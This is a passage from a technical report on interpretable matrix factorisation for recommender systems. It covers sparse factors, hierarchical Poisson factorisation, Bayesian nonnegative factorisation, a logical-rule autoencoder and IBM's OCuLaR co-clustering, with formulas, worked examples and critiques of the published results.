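| With the L1 penalty | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The difference comes from the penalties' slopes near zero. If t is 0.4, moving x from zero towards t initially reduces the error at a rate of 0.8 per unit. The L1 penalty rises by 1 per unit, so the move would increase the total of error and penalty, and x stays at zero. The squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so a small move towards t lowers the total whenever t isn't zero.

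Unlike the squared penalty, the L1 penalty also distinguishes between rotated versions of a model. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71). Its length is still 1, but the sum of its absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, so training favours the version with the zero.

Statisticians often express a penalty as a prior, a probability distribution for the entries before any data are observed. The squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior and the L1 penalty to a Laplace prior, which peaks sharply at zero. In *Sparse Probabilistic Matrix Factorization by Laplace Distribution for Collaborative Filtering*, Jing, Wang and Yang (2015) used Laplace priors for both users and items. They report better results than two established probabilistic factorisations on Netflix and MovieLens data, especially for items with few ratings.

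### Blind compressive sensing: dense users and sparse items

Gogna and Majumdar (2015), in *Blind Compressive Sensing Framework for Collaborative Filtering*, make only the item vectors sparse. They first estimate the overall average and the biases and subtract them from each rating, leaving $z_{ui} = r_{ui} - \mu - b_u - b_i$. They then solve

$$\min_{P,Q} \sum_{(u,i)\in\kappa} (z_{ui} - p_u \cdot q_i)^2 + \lambda_P \sum_u \lVert p_u \rVert^2 + \lambda_Q \sum_i \sum_k |q_{ik}|$$

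They treat the two sides differently because a person usually likes or dislikes every trait to some extent, whereas a film either has a trait or lacks it. A children's film, for example, has no violence, so its entry for violence should be exactly zero.

They also give a mathematical reason for keeping user vectors dense. Compressive sensing is a theory of how to recover a mostly zero signal from a few measurements, and in the "blind" version the model must also learn the patterns that make up the signal. Here the signal is a film's vector and the measurements are its known ratings. A rating carries information about the film's entry on a factor only if the user's entry on that factor is not zero, so dense user vectors make each rating informative about all the film's entries.

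Training alternates between the user vectors and the item vectors. The algorithm fills the gaps in the table with its current predictions and solves for the user vectors. It then fills the gaps again, takes a gradient step on the item vectors, and applies the L1 subtraction rule to each of their entries.

Gogna and Majumdar used 50 factors and two MovieLens datasets. They divided the ratings into three, five or ten equal parts, tested on each part in turn after training on the others, and averaged over 100 runs. The table gives the MAE.

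| Dataset | Parts | Sparse items | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 3 | 0.742 | 0.800 |
| MovieLens 100K | 5 | 0.722 | 0.743 |
| MovieLens 100K | 10 | 0.714 | 0.731 |
| MovieLens 1M | 3 | 0.684 | 0.699 |
| MovieLens 1M | 5 | 0.676 | 0.694 |
| MovieLens 1M | 10 | 0.671 | 0.691 |

The sparse model's error is 2 to 7 percent lower than that of unconstrained factorisation trained by stochastic gradient descent, and 0.5 to 2 percent lower than that of the best of the other methods tested.

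It isn't clear that sparsity caused the improvement. The paper also reports results for an older blind compressive sensing algorithm, designed for MRI scans, which also uses an L1 penalty. With MovieLens 100K split into five parts, that algorithm's error was 0.7430, almost the same as the 0.7432 of unconstrained factorisation. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training procedure.

The evidence on readability is even weaker, because Gogna and Majumdar don't report how many item entries were zero or list the films that belong to any factor. The entries can also be negative, so the few terms in a score can cancel each other.

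Dense user vectors may not be necessary for accuracy either. *Learning Sparse Representations of Multimodal Content for Enhanced Cold Item Recommendation* (2026) found that cutting user vectors to the same number of nonzero entries as item vectors did little harm to the rankings, though it studied a different task, recommending new items from their content.

### Hierarchical Poisson factorisation

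Gopalan, Hofman and Blei (2013), in *Scalable Recommendation with Poisson Factorization*, encourage sparsity on both sides with a prior that allows only positive values. Their model, hierarchical Poisson factorisation (HPF), treats each cell of the table as a count, with zero for items the user did not choose:

$$p_{uk} \sim \text{Gamma}(a,\, \xi_u), \qquad q_{ik} \sim \text{Gamma}(c,\, \eta_i), \qquad r_{ui} \sim \text{Poisson}(p_u \cdot q_i)$$

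A Poisson distribution gives probabilities for the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, and here its mean is the model's score. A gamma distribution covers positive numbers and has two parameters, the shape followed by the rate. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. The rates $\xi_u$ and $\eta_i$ also have gamma priors, so the model can represent very active users and very popular items.

The gamma prior's shape parameter controls sparsity. The gamma density is proportional to $x^{a-1}e^{-\xi x}$, so when $a$ is below 1, it rises without limit as $x$ approaches zero. Gopalan and colleagues set both $a$ and $c$ to 0.3. With a rate of 1, about 28 percent of entries drawn from this prior are below 0.01, and 8 percent are above 1. With a shape of 3 and the same mean, only about one entry in 6,500 would be below 0.01.

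During training, the model divides the credit for each of a user's choices among the factors. If $n_{uk}$ is the total credit that factor k receives from user u's choices, the estimated entry is

$$p_{uk} = \frac{a + n_{uk}}{\xi_u + \sum_i q_{ik}}$$

Suppose a user has chosen 20 items, the model attributes 15 to factor 1 and 5 to factor 2, and the denominator is 50 for every factor. The user's entries are then 0.306 and 0.106 on those two factors and 0.006 on all the others. The small entries never reach zero, so a readable explanation must omit entries below some cut-off.

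Gopalan and colleagues tested HPF with 100 factors on scientists' article libraries, song plays, *New York Times* clicks and Netflix ratings. The largest dataset had 1.6 million users. On every dataset, HPF had better precision and recall in the top 20 recommendations than ordinary factorisation, NMF and the topic model LDA, and its precision was up to 8 percentage points higher.

Gopalan and colleagues did not compare HPF with the confidence-weighted factorisation for implicit feedback described earlier. Cortes did, on three datasets with default settings, and HPF had much lower precision@5. With 40 factors, HPF scored 0.082 against 0.141 on Last.fm listening records, and 0.036 against 0.073 on a larger collection of song plays that Gopalan and colleagues had also used. On that larger collection, HPF did better on a measure of the whole ranking, the chance that a held-back item ranks above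 a random other item (0.96 against 0.89). HPF's advantage therefore depends on the competitor and the measure, and neither study isolates the effect of sparsity.

### Sparse decoders and sparse encoders

In *Sparse Encoding for More-Interpretable Feature-Selecting Representations in Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, Chang, Han and colleagues (2020) argue that it is often wrong to read an HPF factor with a few large item entries as being about those items. They distinguish between the decoder, which turns a user's factor values into predictions, and the encoder, which turns the user's data into factor values. In HPF, the item matrix Q is the decoder, so a sparse Q shows which predictions a factor affects, but not which items determine a user's value on that factor.

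A small example with ordinary least squares shows how the two can differ. Let films A, B and C have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The best-fitting value for a user's first factor is

$$p_{u1} = \frac{2r_{uA} + r_{uB} - r_{uC}}{3}$$

The decoder is sparse, but the encoder uses all three films, so the rating for film C affects the user's value on factor 1 even though C has a zero on that factor. A user who rates the films 2, 3 and 1 gets a value of 2 on factor 1. If the rating for C were 4, that value would fall to 1, because factor 2 would then account for more of the rating for B.

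Chang and colleagues therefore write the encoder into the model and make that sparse instead. In their basic version, with $m_i$ for the average count of item i,

$$p_{uk} = \sum_i a_{ik}\, \frac{r_{ui}}{m_i}$$

Most of the weights $a_{ik}$ are close to zero, so a few items determine each factor value. The weights have a horseshoe prior, which pulls small values strongly towards zero but shrinks large ones less than an L1 penalty does. Each item also has a background rate, which can account for its counts if they are unrelated to the other items.

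They tested this on three simulated tables, each with 50,000 users and 30 items. In one, every count was random noise, and the model correctly left all 30 items out of the factors. In the other two, ten items had shared structure and 20 were noise, and the model separated them correctly. Standard HPF put noise items into its factors in all three cases, so a reader could have seen patterns that did not exist.

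The real-data example used about 1.95 million hospital visits by Medicare patients in place of users, 136 diagnosis categories in place of items, and four factors. One factor concerned lung problems. Lower respiratory disorders seemed to matter most in its decoder, but heart disease had the largest weight in its encoder. Lung cancer was barely visible in the decoder because it is rare, but a lung cancer diagnosis strongly raised the factor's value.

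The tests did not include recommendations. A sparse encoder also doesn't guarantee stable factors, and in one simulation the factors changed with the number of users. The ten structured items were so strongly correlated that many sparse descriptions fitted them about equally well, and the fitted model was only one of these.

### What more zeros cost

Vančura, Spišák and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, measured accuracy at several levels of sparsity. They modified ELSA, a model that represents each user as the sum of the vectors of the items they chose. The same item matrix serves as encoder and decoder, so anyone can trace each term in a score to past choices that share the factor.

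After each update, the method keeps the largest entries of each item vector, positive or negative, and sets the rest to zero, rather than using an L1 penalty. It starts with 4,096 factors and gradually reduces the number of entries it keeps. The table shows nDCG@100, a ranking measure that gives more credit for correct items near the top of a list of 100. Higher scores are better.

| Nonzero entries per item | Goodbooks | MovieLens 20M | Netflix |
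|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.489 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| 128 | 0.491 | 0.427 | 0.393 |
| 64 | 0.488 | 0.421 | 0.389 |
| 32 | 0.483 | 0.412 | 0.382 |
| 16 | 0.477 | 0.399 | 0.373 |
| 8 | 0.469 | 0.379 | 0.357 |

With 128 nonzero entries, the model loses almost nothing, but a sum of up to 128 terms is too long to read. With eight, it loses 4 percent on the book data, 12 percent on MovieLens and 10 percent on Netflix.

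Training a dense model with only a few factors would also give short sums, but it loses more accuracy. A dense version with 16 factors scored 0.270, 0.339 and 0.307 on the three datasets, well below the sparse model with eight nonzero entries per item. The sparse model's drawback is that someone may have to work out what thousands of factors mean to write all the explanations, even though each explanation is short.

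The L1 penalty did worse in Cortes's experiments. It produced many exact zeros, but Cortes reports a large drop in ranking performance, without giving figures. The drop may have occurred because an L1 penalty also shrinks the large entries, as in the example where 2 became 1.5, whereas Vančura and colleagues' method does not penalise the entries it keeps. Cortes also found that the L1 version needed completely different training settings, so poor tuning may account for some of the drop.

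### Whether the items belong together

Sparsity makes a factor easier to inspect by shortening its list of items, but those items may have nothing recognisable in common. The L1 penalty depends only on the sizes of the entries, so it is the same for a factor containing ten westerns as for one containing ten unrelated films with equal entries.

The evidence from recommenders is mostly examples. Gopalan and colleagues show three of the 100 factors from each of two datasets, with labels such as "Personal Finance" and "Biodiesel". Vančura and colleagues grouped books by their largest factor and had a language model label the groups. They found sensible groups, such as detective fiction, but describe this evaluation as qualitative and limited to one dataset.

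Topic-model researchers use a stricter method, the intrusion test, which *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes. They show people the top words of a topic together with one word from elsewhere, and ask which word doesn't belong. If the topic is coherent, the intruder is easy to spot. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) applies the test to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Three judges found intruders more accurately in sparse vectors than in dense ones, and their agreement rose from 57 to 71 percent. This supports sparsity in word vectors, but judges would know a catalogue of obscure films less well than they know words.

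Kunkel, Loepp and Ziegler (2018), in *Understanding Latent Factors Using a GWAP*, used a game to test the ten factors of an unconstrained factorisation of MovieLens 20M. Pairs of players saw three films that represented a factor and scored points when both typed the same description. The 84 players made 5,741 guesses and matched 545 times. The descriptions differed between most factors, but they were often broad, and "action" was the most common match for six of the ten factors.

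Kunkel and colleagues chose films that were popular, high on one factor and close to neutral on the others, so the players never saw the many films with mixed entries. Their result shows that people can describe a factor's top films even when the model has no sparsity constraint. A few coherent lists from a sparse model are therefore weak evidence that sparsity made its factors meaningful. A better test would show the same judges factors from sparse and dense models of the same ratings.

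## Bayesian nonnegative factorisation and a six-model accuracy test

In the nonnegative factorisation of the invented table, Ana's entries added up to 1.4 and Cleo's to 0.8, so they could not be read as shares. *A non negative matrix factorization for collaborative filtering recommender systems* (Hernando, Bobadilla and Ortega, 2016) proposed a probabilistic version that fixes the scale of both users and items. It is usually called Bayesian nonnegative matrix factorisation, or BNMF. Each factor stands for a group of people with similar tastes. A user's K entries are the probabilities of belonging to each group and sum to one, and an item's entries are each group's probability of liking it.

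### How the model generates a rating

The model assumes a random process behind the ratings, and training works backwards from the ratings to the groups. For ratings from 1 to 5 stars, the process is

$$p_u \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha,\dots,\alpha), \qquad q_{ik} \sim \text{Beta}(\beta,\beta)$$

$$z_{ui} \sim \text{Categorical}(p_u), \qquad r_{ui} = 1 + s_{ui} \;\text{ with }\; s_{ui} \sim \text{Binomial}(4,\; q_{i,z_{ui}})$$

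Every user gets a share in each group, and every item gets a number between 0 and 1 for each group. When a user rates an item, the process picks one group at random, using the user's shares as the probabilities. It then tosses a biased coin four times, with that group's number for the item as the chance of heads. The rating is one star plus one for each head, so four tosses cover the five-star scale. Because a group is picked for each rating, the same person can rate one film as a member of group 1 and the next as a member of group 2.

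Suppose Ana's shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the two groups' numbers for a film are 0.9 and 0.4. The chance of heads on any one toss is

$$p_u \cdot q_i = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80$$

Four tosses give 3.2 heads on average, so the expected rating is 4.2 stars. This is the usual dot product, but here it follows from the rules of probability. The chance that Ana rates as a member of each group is multiplied by that group's chance of heads, and the results are added. The entries also have a fixed scale, which plain nonnegative factorisation lacks, so readers can tell that 0.4 is slightly below the middle and 0.9 is near the top.

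"Probability of liking" is a loose description. A value of 0.5 means that the group gives the film three stars on average. If liking a film means giving it at least four stars, a member of that group has only a 31 percent chance of liking it. At 0.9 the chance is 95 percent. A single group can't be split between people who give a film one star and people who give it five, so a divisive film needs at least two groups.

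Harsh raters are hard for this model to fit because it has no user bias. A prediction is a weighted average of the groups' values, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Cleo gives every film two stars, so to match her ratings, the model needs at least one of her groups to have a value that low for each film. It may therefore end up with a group that describes how some people use the rating scale rather than what they like.

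### Training and the two parameters

Nobody knows which group produced each rating, so training starts from random values and alternates between two steps. The first step divides the credit for each rating among the groups. Suppose Ana's shares are currently equal and she gives the film above five stars. A member of group 1 would do so with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.656, and a member of group 2 with probability 0.4⁴, or 0.026. Group 1 therefore gets about 96 percent of the credit. If she had given the film two stars, group 2 would have got 99 percent. The full algorithm works the same way but also allows for uncertainty in the current values.

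The second step adds up the credit to get new shares and likings. Write $\lambda_{uik}$ for the part of user u's rating of item i that goes to group k, $r^+_{ui}$ for the number of heads and $r^-_{ui}$ for the number of tails. The sums, as *Matrix Factorization-Based Clustering for Sparse Data in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives them, are

$$\gamma_{uk} = \alpha + \sum_i \lambda_{uik}, \qquad \varepsilon^+_{ik} = \beta + \sum_u \lambda_{uik}\, r^+_{ui}, \qquad \varepsilon^-_{ik} = \beta + \sum_u \lambda_{uik}\, r^-_{ui}$$

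A user's share in group k is $\gamma_{uk}$ divided by the sum of that user's $\gamma$ values over all groups. The group's liking for an item is $\varepsilon^+_{ik} / (\varepsilon^+_{ik} + \varepsilon^-_{ik})$, roughly the proportion of coin flips that come up heads.

The parameter α controls how much the groups overlap. For example, a model with four groups might credit eight of a user's ten ratings to group 1 and two to group 2. The user's shares in the four groups are then 0.76, 0.20, 0.02 and 0.02 if α = 0.2, or 0.67, 0.21, 0.06 and 0.06 if α = 0.8. The effect builds up during training, because a group with a small share also gets less credit in the next round. As α approaches zero, each user tends towards a single group.

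The *BNMF* page in the documentation for CF4J, the research group's software library, describes β as the amount of evidence the algorithm needs to infer that a group likes an item. β has the same effect as adding β heads and β tails to the evidence for every item in every group. If a group's only evidence about a film is two five-star ratings, the group's liking for the film is 0.72 with β = 5 and 0.57 with β = 25. After a hundred five-star ratings, the values are 0.99 and 0.94, so the choice of β matters much less.

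*Recommender systems clustering using Bayesian non negative matrix factorization* (Bobadilla, Bojorque and colleagues, 2017) also uses the shares to sort users into clusters. The 2025 clustering study tested this on 20 random subsets of MovieLens 1M. Clusters became less compact as α rose, and predictions became more accurate as β rose, with low errors when β was above 40. The study attributes the gain in accuracy to group membership being more reliable when β is high. A simpler explanation is that a high β pulls likings based on few ratings towards the middle, and predictions near the middle usually have smaller errors than extreme ones. This could make groups harder to interpret, because the likings for rarely rated films would all be close to 0.5.

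The shares are also less certain than they look. Suppose the two groups' likings for a film are 0.8 and 0.3, which gives Ana a score of 0.70. If we move the likings apart, to 0.9 and 0.2, and change Ana's share in group 1 from 0.80 to 0.71, her score stays at 0.70. The same adjustment preserves the average prediction for every user and film, as long as every liking stays between 0 and 1.

Training can still distinguish the two versions, because BNMF also predicts how ratings spread around their average. The first version gives Ana a 33 percent chance of awarding five stars, and the second gives her 47 percent. Plain nonnegative factorisation trained on squared error does not model this spread. The spread may do little to distinguish the versions in practice, because each user usually rates a film only once, and using it depends on ratings being distributed like the number of heads in four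 coin tosses.

### Six models on four datasets

Bobadilla, Dueñas-Lerín and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Matrix Factorization Models for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, compared BNMF with five other factorisations. Two of the researchers, Bobadilla and Ortega, had also helped to develop BNMF and the Bernoulli model. The other five were:

- *Probabilistic factorisation*, the unconstrained model without bias terms.
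- *Biased factorisation*, which adds the overall average and the user and item biases.
- *Plain nonnegative factorisation*.
- *Bernoulli factorisation*, which trains a separate factorisation for each possible rating, predicts the most probable one and reports its probability as a measure of reliability.
- *User ratings profile*, an older model from 2003 that, like BNMF, treats each user as a mixture of types.

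The experiments used MovieLens 100K, MovieLens 1M, FilmTrust and MyAnimeList. FilmTrust has 35,497 film ratings from 1,508 users, on a scale from 0 to 5 in half-star steps. MyAnimeList has 548,967 ratings of Japanese animation from 19,179 users, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average user has over 100 ratings in the MovieLens datasets but about 24 in FilmTrust and 29 in MyAnimeList. The paper lists FilmTrust as having 12 percent of all possible user-film ratings, but its counts of users, films and ratings give 1.1 percent.

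The researchers split the ratings into four parts and tested on each in turn. They trained with 4, 8 and 12 factors for 20, 50, 75 and 100 rounds. The table gives the MAE averaged over these settings.

| Model | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | FilmTrust | MyAnimeList |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 0.770 | 0.729 | 0.863 | 1.110 |
| Biased | 0.754 | 0.712 | 0.652 | 0.926 |
| Plain nonnegative | 0.804 | 0.744 | 0.876 | 1.147 |
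| Bernoulli | 0.805 | 0.748 | 0.712 | 1.034 |
| BNMF | 0.748 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.943 |
| User ratings profile | 0.837 | 0.795 | 0.831 | 1.159 |

BNMF has the lowest error on both MovieLens datasets, and biased factorisation has the lowest on the other two. Their errors never differ by more than 3 percent. On MovieLens 100K the difference is 0.006 stars, which may be due to chance, since the paper reports no measure of variation between runs.

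The biases seem to matter most when users have few ratings. Adding them to the unconstrained model cuts the error by 2 percent on MovieLens 1M but by 24 percent on FilmTrust. Two dozen ratings may be enough to estimate how generously someone rates, but they are less useful for working out which of several groups the person belongs to. BNMF has no bias terms, yet its error on FilmTrust is close to that of biased factorisation, possibly because β keeps its estimates of what each group likes conservative.

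The user ratings profile model also treats users as mixtures of types, but it has the highest error on three of the four datasets, so this approach does not guarantee accuracy. One possible reason is that the model must learn a separate probability for every star level of every item in each type, while BNMF learns only one number per item in each group.

### Different winners for rankings

The models rank differently when the task is to choose a short list. Bobadilla and colleagues counted a recommendation as correct if the user had given the item at least four stars, or eight points on MyAnimeList. In lists of up to ten items, the two unconstrained models, probabilistic and biased factorisation, had the best precision, followed by BNMF and plain nonnegative factorisation, then the other two. Recall did not differ appreciably between the models.

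The unconstrained models also led on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), the position-weighted measure from the tests of ELSA. If $g_j$ is the value to the user of the item in position j, for instance its rating, then

$$\text{DCG@}N = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{g_j}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad \text{NDCG@}N = \frac{\text{DCG@}N}{\text{DCG@}N \text{ of the best possible order}}$$

Suppose a model ranks three films that the user rated 3, 5 and 4, in that order. The sum is 3/1 + 5/1.58 + 4/2 = 8.15. The best order, 5, 4, 3, would give 9.02, so the NDCG is 0.90. In their summary, the researchers grade each model with one to three plus signs. The two unconstrained models get three for NDCG, and the other four get one.

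A model with small errors can still rank films in the wrong order. Suppose a user would give film A five stars and film B four. A model that predicts 4.4 and 4.5 has an average error of only 0.55 but puts B first. Predictions close to the average carry this risk because small errors can reverse their order. MAE also covers every hidden rating, including those of films the user disliked, while the recommendation list depends only on the films with the highest predictions.

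The constraint on shares may be another reason. BNMF computes every user's scores as a weighted average of the same 4, 8 or 12 sets of group likings, so it cannot represent someone whose tastes are more extreme than those of any group. An unconstrained user vector can represent such tastes because its entries may be large or negative. Bobadilla and colleagues did not test which of these explanations is right.

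Their ranking test may also have been fairly easy. The precision charts cover roughly 0.65 to 0.95, whereas the best precision in Cortes's tests on listening records was 0.14. The difference suggests that the models only had to rank films the user had rated, without finding them among thousands of others. This is only a guess, however, because the two studies used different data.

Averaging over the settings also hides how well each model does at its best setting. Suppose one model has an error of 0.68 at its best setting and 0.80 at its worst, while another always scores 0.73. The first has the worse average, 0.74, but an engineer who tuned both would choose it. In the sparse-factor experiments described earlier, Gogna and Majumdar's unconstrained factorisation had an MAE of 0.699 on MovieLens 1M after training on two thirds of the ratings. That is lower than either unconstrained result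 here, even though the models here trained on three quarters of the ratings. With better settings, the unconstrained models might have come closer to BNMF's 0.693, or even matched or beaten it.

The averages also don't show how accuracy changes with the number of groups. This matters for readability because a person can learn what 4 groups stand for more easily than 12. If the 4-group version is nearly as accurate, there is little reason to use more groups.

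Bobadilla and colleagues recommend BNMF when a service needs to explain its recommendations, and either nonnegative model when someone needs to interpret the factors. This advice is based on the form of the models, since the experiments measured accuracy, novelty and diversity but did not test whether anyone understood a group or an explanation.

### Whether nonnegativity lowers accuracy

Researchers have cited Lee, Sun and Lebanon (2012), *A Comparative Study of Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, for the claim that nonnegativity makes predictions less accurate. Bobadilla and colleagues say in their introduction that nonnegativity reduces prediction errors, but in their own results the error of plain nonnegative factorisation is 1.5 to 4.4 percent higher than that of probabilistic factorisation on all four datasets.

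An unconstrained model can represent every nonnegative factorisation with the same K, so its best fit to the training data is at least as good as the constrained model's. Either model may be more accurate on hidden ratings, because the constrained one has less freedom to fit noise.

BNMF shows that a nonnegative model need not be less accurate at predicting ratings. Its error is lower than that of probabilistic factorisation on every dataset, by 3 to 5 percent on MovieLens and by 15 to 23 percent on the other two. But the models also differ in their priors, and BNMF adds a binomial model of ratings and the constraint that each user's factors sum to one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of nonnegativity.

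The comparison between the plain versions is also uneven. Bobadilla and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalty weights for the unconstrained models and several values of α and β for BNMF. They list no such settings for plain nonnegative factorisation, so it had less protection against fitting noise. A fairer test would apply the same penalty to two models that differ only in whether they allow negative entries.

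### A model made of logical rules

All six models are small factorisations with at most 12 factors, and Bobadilla and colleagues leave neural networks to future work. In *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations*, Pan, Wei and Zhu (2026) compared neural recommenders with a readable model that replaces latent factors with rules about what the user has watched.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the input is a user's history, with a 1 for every item the user chose and a 0 for the rest. Each rule has a weight between −1 and 1 for every item. A weight above 0.5 adds the condition that the user has chosen the item, a weight below −0.5 adds the condition that the user has not, and any weight in between leaves the item out of the rule. Each rule also has a learned switch that makes it either an AND rule, which holds when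 all its conditions are met, or an OR rule, which holds when at least one is.

In this report's notation, $p_{uk}$ is 1 if rule k holds for user u and 0 if it doesn't, and $q_{ik}$ is the weight that the rule gives to item i. With an item bias $b_i$, the score is

$$\hat r_{ui} = b_i + \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{uk}\, q_{ik}$$

The model therefore still uses the arithmetic of matrix factorisation, but the user's entries come directly from a readable test of their history. In one example, it recommends *The Green Mile* to a user who has watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*. An AND rule that requires all three films adds 0.87 to the score, and an OR rule that requires at least one of *Shawshank*, *The Godfather*, *Schindler's List* and *Goodfellas* adds 0.72.

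Rules that are either true or false are hard to train with gradient descent, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. During training, Pan and colleagues calculate the output with the exact true-or-false rules but use a smooth approximation to calculate the weight updates. The finished model uses only the exact rules.

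They compared it with matrix factorisation, an ordinary autoencoder and MultVAE, a probabilistic autoencoder from 2018. They treated every rating or review as a positive choice and used 70 percent of them for training, 10 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. The table shows NDCG@20 on two MovieLens datasets and a set of reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses.

| Model | MovieLens 100K | MovieLens 1M | Yelp |
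|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 0.348 | 0.306 | 0.075 |
| Autoencoder | 0.339 | 0.310 | 0.095 |
| MultVAE | 0.353 | 0.323 | 0.095 |
| Logical rules | 0.358 | 0.326 | 0.098 |

The rule model scores highest on all three datasets, beating MultVAE by 1 to 3 percent and matrix factorisation by 3 to 31 percent. Pan and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between runs, which matters for a lead as small as the one over MultVAE. MultVAE was eight years old by then, and the test included no newer recommender and no readable factorisation such as BNMF. The test is good evidence that a readable model can compete with a well-known neural one, but not that it can match the best available.

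Much of the accuracy depends on selecting AND or OR separately for each rule. When Pan and colleagues fixed half the rules as AND and half as OR, the scores fell by 12.5 percent on MovieLens 100K, 16.7 percent on MovieLens 1M and 40.9 percent on Yelp, which put them below ordinary matrix factorisation on all three datasets.

The number of rules is a problem for readability. The researchers tried five sizes on MovieLens 1M, from 500 to 10,000 rules, and the model did best with 2,000. Nothing forces a rule's item weights to be zero, so every rule that holds for a user can raise or lower the score of every film. The *Green Mile* example lists two rules, but Pan and colleagues don't report how many rules usually hold for one user or how much of a score the largest few account for. If hundreds hold at once, a person can easily check each rule and still be unable to follow the whole sum.

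## Overlapping groups of users and items at IBM and Twitter

Most of the tests described so far used stored data, but IBM and Twitter (now X) have used factorisations with readable factors in working systems. IBM's model advised salespeople, and Twitter's helped choose the posts in its main feed. In both models, each latent factor stands for a group, and a user or item can belong to several groups.

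### A recommender for salespeople

*Scalable and interpretable product recommendations via overlapping co-clustering* (Heckel, Vlachos and colleagues, 2016) describes OCuLaR, a system that recommends IBM products for client companies. The recommendations go to the salesperson responsible for the client, who may look after hundreds of clients and has to decide which opportunities to pursue. A sale can be worth thousands or even millions of dollars, so a salesperson needs more detailed reasons than someone choosing a film. The system can also name the other companies that bought the product, whereas a public shop would normally keep its customers' names private.

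The data are implicit feedback, where $r_{ui}$ is 1 if client u has bought product i and 0 otherwise, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean the client isn't interested.

Each of the K latent factors stands for a co-cluster, a group of clients together with the group of products they tend to buy. The nonnegative entries $p_{uk}$ and $q_{ik}$ measure how strongly client u and product i, respectively, belong to co-cluster k. Zero means the client or product is outside the co-cluster.

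The groups need to overlap because a company usually has several needs. Heckel and colleagues illustrate this with 12 clients and 12 products in three overlapping co-clusters, with three gaps that a person can easily spot as recommendations. Modularity, a common method for finding communities that don't overlap, drew the wrong boundaries and would have found only one of the three. BIGCLAM, which allows overlap but doesn't penalise large values, did the same, so allowing overlap is not enough by itself.

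### From co-clusters to a probability

OCuLaR gives each co-cluster a separate chance of producing a purchase. For co-cluster k, that chance is

$$1 - e^{-p_{uk}\, q_{ik}}$$

It is zero if either the client or the product is outside the co-cluster, and it approaches one as their entries grow. The client ends up without the product only if every co-cluster fails to produce the purchase. If the co-clusters act independently, we can multiply their chances of failing:

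$$1 - P(r_{ui}=1) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} e^{-p_{uk}\, q_{ik}} = e^{-p_u \cdot q_i}, \qquad P(r_{ui}=1) = 1 - e^{-p_u \cdot q_i}$$

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the usual dot product appears inside the probability. A higher dot product means a higher probability, so ranking by either gives the same list. The formula is also the probability that a Poisson count with mean $p_u \cdot q_i$ is at least one, so OCuLaR is closely related to hierarchical Poisson factorisation.

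The independence assumption is strong. The model treats two co-clusters with nearly the same members as separate reasons to buy, although they may describe one buying pattern. Training can compensate by making their entries smaller, so the probability may be about right even though the explanation counts the same reason twice.

### Fitting the groups to purchases

Training looks for the entries that make the purchase records most likely, with a penalty on large values:

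$$\min_{P \ge 0,\; Q \ge 0}\; -\!\!\sum_{r_{ui}=1} \log\big(1 - e^{-p_u \cdot q_i}\big) + \sum_{r_{ui}=0} p_u \cdot q_i + \lambda \Big( \sum_u \lVert p_u \rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert q_i \rVert^2 \Big)$$

The first sum is large when the model gives a low probability to purchases that happened, and the second is large when the model gives high scores to pairs with no purchase.

Heckel and colleagues liken this to methods that give unknown pairs less weight than purchases, because the second sum rises only in proportion to the score. In terms of probability, however, the objective weights both equally. A purchase that the model gave a 1 percent chance adds 4.6 to the total, and so does a missing purchase that it gave a 99 percent chance. The model therefore estimates how likely a purchase is to be on record, not how likely the client would be to buy if a salesperson called.

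The algorithm takes one gradient step for the item vectors, then one for the user vectors, and repeats until the objective stops falling. For an item, with step size α, the step is

$$q_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; q_i - \alpha\, g_i\big), \qquad g_i = -\sum_{u:\, r_{ui}=1} \frac{p_u}{e^{p_u \cdot q_i} - 1} + \sum_{u:\, r_{ui}=0} p_u + 2\lambda q_i$$

The algorithm applies the maximum to each entry separately, so any entry that a step would make negative becomes zero. This is the projection in projected gradient descent. Before accepting a step, the algorithm reduces α until the objective falls by enough.

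For example, a product might belong to a single co-cluster with three clients, each with an entry of 1, two of whom have bought it. We ignore the penalty here. If the product's entry is 0.5, the model gives each client a 39 percent chance of having bought it. The gradient is −2/0.649 + 1 = −2.08, so a step of size 0.1 raises the entry to 0.71 and the chance to 51 percent. The entry settles at 1.10, where the chance is two thirds, the same as the proportion of the group that bought the product. With several co-clusters and clients of different strengths, the match is less exact, but an entry still reflects how common the product is within the group.

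The sum over clients who have not bought a product would be slow to compute directly, because most clients haven't bought most products. The algorithm instead adds up all the client vectors once and, for each product, subtracts the vectors of its buyers. The work per round is then proportional to the number of purchases and the number of co-clusters.

Entries can be exactly zero without an L1 penalty. Suppose one of a co-cluster's ten clients has bought a product, and another co-cluster already gives that purchase a score of 2. If all ten clients have an entry of 1, the purchase pushes the product's entry up with a force of only 0.16, while the nine clients without the product push it down with a force of 9. The entry therefore stays at exactly zero, which leaves the product outside the co-cluster. In effect, each client who hasn't bought the product adds to an L1 penalty on the product's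 entry.

But every recorded purchase needs at least one co-cluster to account for it. If $p_u \cdot q_i$ were zero, the model would give the purchase a probability of zero, and the objective would be infinite. A one-off purchase that fits no pattern therefore forces the client and the product into some group together, at least weakly. Bias terms would give the model another way to account for such purchases and for products that sell to nearly everyone. Heckel and colleagues tried them but dropped them because they didn't improve the recommendations. They didn't test whether biases made the groups cleaner.

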